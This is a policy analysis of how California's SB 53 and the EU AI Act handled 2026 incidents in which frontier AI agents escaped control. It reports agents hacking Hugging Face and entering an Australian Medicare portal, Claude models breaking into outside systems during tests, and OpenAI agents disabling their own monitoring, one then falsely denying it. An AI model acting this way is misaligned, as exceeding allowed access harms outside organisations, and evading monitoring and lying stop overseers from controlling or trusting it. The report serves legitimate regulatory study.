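California's first major action against a frontier developer over loss of control relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

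The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support part of a claim under it, but the state did not need SB 53 to bring one.

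California probably used the older laws partly because they offer stronger remedies. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The Unfair Competition Law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring $1 million in fines, the maximum that SB 53 sets for a single violation.

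Many of the allegations nevertheless resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but removed safeguards during testing and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI missed earlier signs that they had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. SB 53 might not cover every policy in the complaint, though, because the duty to follow a published framework would not extend to internal rules that OpenAI never published as part of it.

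OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the hack and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint's claims are allegations, and the case was only weeks old in early December.

Whatever the outcome, the dispute suggests that California was not getting the information it wanted. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. Fifteen states also joined a coalition demanding transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). SB 53 was supposed to produce this kind of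 information routinely. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the tasks California still faces.

### Testing the incidents against SB 53

California has published no figures on the incidents developers have reported. Its first annual summary is due by January 2027. The cases already public suggest that the summary could show very few incidents even if many occurred that year.

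In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, by Information Age (November 2026), reported that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had lost control of a model, but under SB 53 that counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

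Anthropic's cases fall outside the definition for the same reason. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined, so the clause on deceiving a developer would not apply either.

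A less dramatic incident comes closest to qualifying as reportable. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that one of them then falsely denied it. This happened in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI would have to report the incident only if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could argue that an over-persistent agent had misread its instructions, but a regulator could answer that hiding the loss of monitoring is how a small failure might grow into a catastrophe.

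| Incident in 2026 | Death or injury | Deception of the developer | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | None reported | None reported | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | None reported | Arguable | Probably not |
| Claude models enter outside systems during tests | None reported | None found by Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI agents weaken their own monitoring | None reported | One false denial | Possibly |

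OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is possible that none of those cases met the definition in California's law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which covers the Commission's first enforcement steps, indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. California's law, though written for such companies, apparently did not require a notice of the hack.

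In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and by adding stronger cybersecurity rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who thought the changes could create a regulatory "moat" by raising costs for smaller rivals but might also be necessary. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused great cost and delay, which gave it an obvious interest in having competitors bear similar costs.

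### Failures at the leading companies

The incidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published safety frameworks for years, signed every major pledge and topped the audits. This does not fit the view that careful leaders need protection from a few careless laggards. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that Meta's models were also involved in a hacking incident.

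However, incident counts are a poor way to rank companies. Only a developer with very capable agents can have one break into a well-defended system. The public also knows about many of these cases because the companies disclosed them, and a secretive company could have had as many incidents or more without outsiders knowing. The list therefore doesn't show that xAI or DeepSeek contains its models better than Anthropic does.

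The incidents are stronger evidence about common practice. If OpenAI is right that every major laboratory has the same problem, then a law that brings other companies up to the leaders' standard would spread practices that have already failed. Lawmakers would need to require something few companies were doing, such as continuous monitoring during training.

If Bonta is right that OpenAI broke its own policies, the standard may have been adequate but poorly followed. That would support a different part of the case for SB 53, the penalty for breaking a published promise, although the company needing the penalty would be a leader. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI's policies might have prevented the first escape if it had followed them and still be too weak for the models it plans to train next.

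### The EU's first enforcement steps

In March 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties, an official from its AI Office said that larger providers had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is one official's impression, but it suggests that a binding duty changes companies' behavior less when nobody can enforce it. It also contradicts the usual assumption that large, established companies comply better.

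Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

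In late August the Commission used one of those powers to request information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This was its first regulatory move under the Act. Euractiv reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and compliance with copyright law. The Commission did not name the companies.

A small staff has to read the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request, and each company may have several models to examine.

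In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the request, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

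Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the incidents happened during testing. The AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers models at that stage, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also notes. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the hacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research. SB 53 explicitly covers risks from a company's internal use of its models but counts very few events as incidents, while the EU counts many more events but may lack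 authority over a model that is still being tested.

Campaigners want the Commission to use all its powers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results independently. California left the same gap in verification when it dropped audits from SB 53, but the AI Office, unlike California's attorney general, already has an explicit power to demand access to a model.

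### Did companies outside the code face stricter treatment?

The Commission had told companies that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models if they declined the code of practice. The public record up to early December shows no sign of this. The August requests went to more companies than had signed the code, so they probably reached both signers and non-signers.

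OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, have received the closest scrutiny since then. No comparable action against Meta has become public, although it refused to sign the code and one of its models was involved in a hacking incident.

This doesn't show that signing makes enforcement more likely. The Commission was reacting to specific incidents, and the companies' signatures were no reason to ignore them. It may also have questioned Meta privately. Signatories could still benefit later from a lighter review or a smaller fine. But a company deciding in December 2026 whether to sign could not point to a non-signatory that had faced visible consequences for refusing, which weakens the incentive the code was supposed to create.

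### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end California's AI regulation before anyone can measure its results. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened some of the states' federal broadband funding. But overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, and SB 53 came into force three weeks later as planned.

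A comprehensive federal AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their victory probably makes a ban on state AI laws without a federal standard less likely, but Congress could still replace those laws with a federal standard.

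The state laws may already be weaker because they could be overridden. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on compliance has to consider that the duty might disappear within a year or two. The effect should be smaller for SB 53 than for most laws, because large developers had already written most of the documents it requires, and those that operate in Europe would still have similar duties there. The effect would be larger for the stronger rules that California's advisers now recommend.

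### What caused the changes?

Several other things changed in the same period as the law. Meta reorganised its AI work under new leadership in mid-2025 and released its next framework with that group's first model. The EU's duties took effect, followed later by its enforcement powers. Models also became capable enough to break into real systems, which gave every developer a reason to strengthen its controls even without a regulator. After July 2026, developers also faced publicity about the Hugging Face hack and the threat of lawsuits under laws much older than SB 53.

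The content of a change can help separate these causes. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework expressly for SB 53 and published it shortly before the deadline, so the law clearly prompted that document. By the company's account, though, much of it reflects practices it had followed for years. Meta's addition of loss of control fits SB 53, but it fits Europe's rules just as well, because the EU code requires every signatory to assess that risk. Meta had refused to sign the code but still had to comply with the Act behind it.

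SB 53 is unlikely to have caused the retreats at OpenAI and Google DeepMind or led xAI to publish model cards on time, because all of these began before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked for stronger rules nearly eight months after SB 53 took effect but only a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, so the hack is the more plausible cause of the request.

None of this shows what the companies would have done without the law. Competition intensified in 2026, but the large developers kept publishing frameworks and system cards. SB 53 may have prevented them from stopping. They may also have continued out of habit, or because Europe and their business customers expected it.

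Mistral, which was subject to the EU's rules but probably not to California's SB 53, had no public framework in June 2026, whereas Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all had one. The comparison is rough because those four had published frameworks before SB 53 existed, so the difference may reflect older habits. Habit could not explain the change if a company like Mistral trained a large enough model, and earned enough, to come under SB 53, and then published its first framework just before the law required one.
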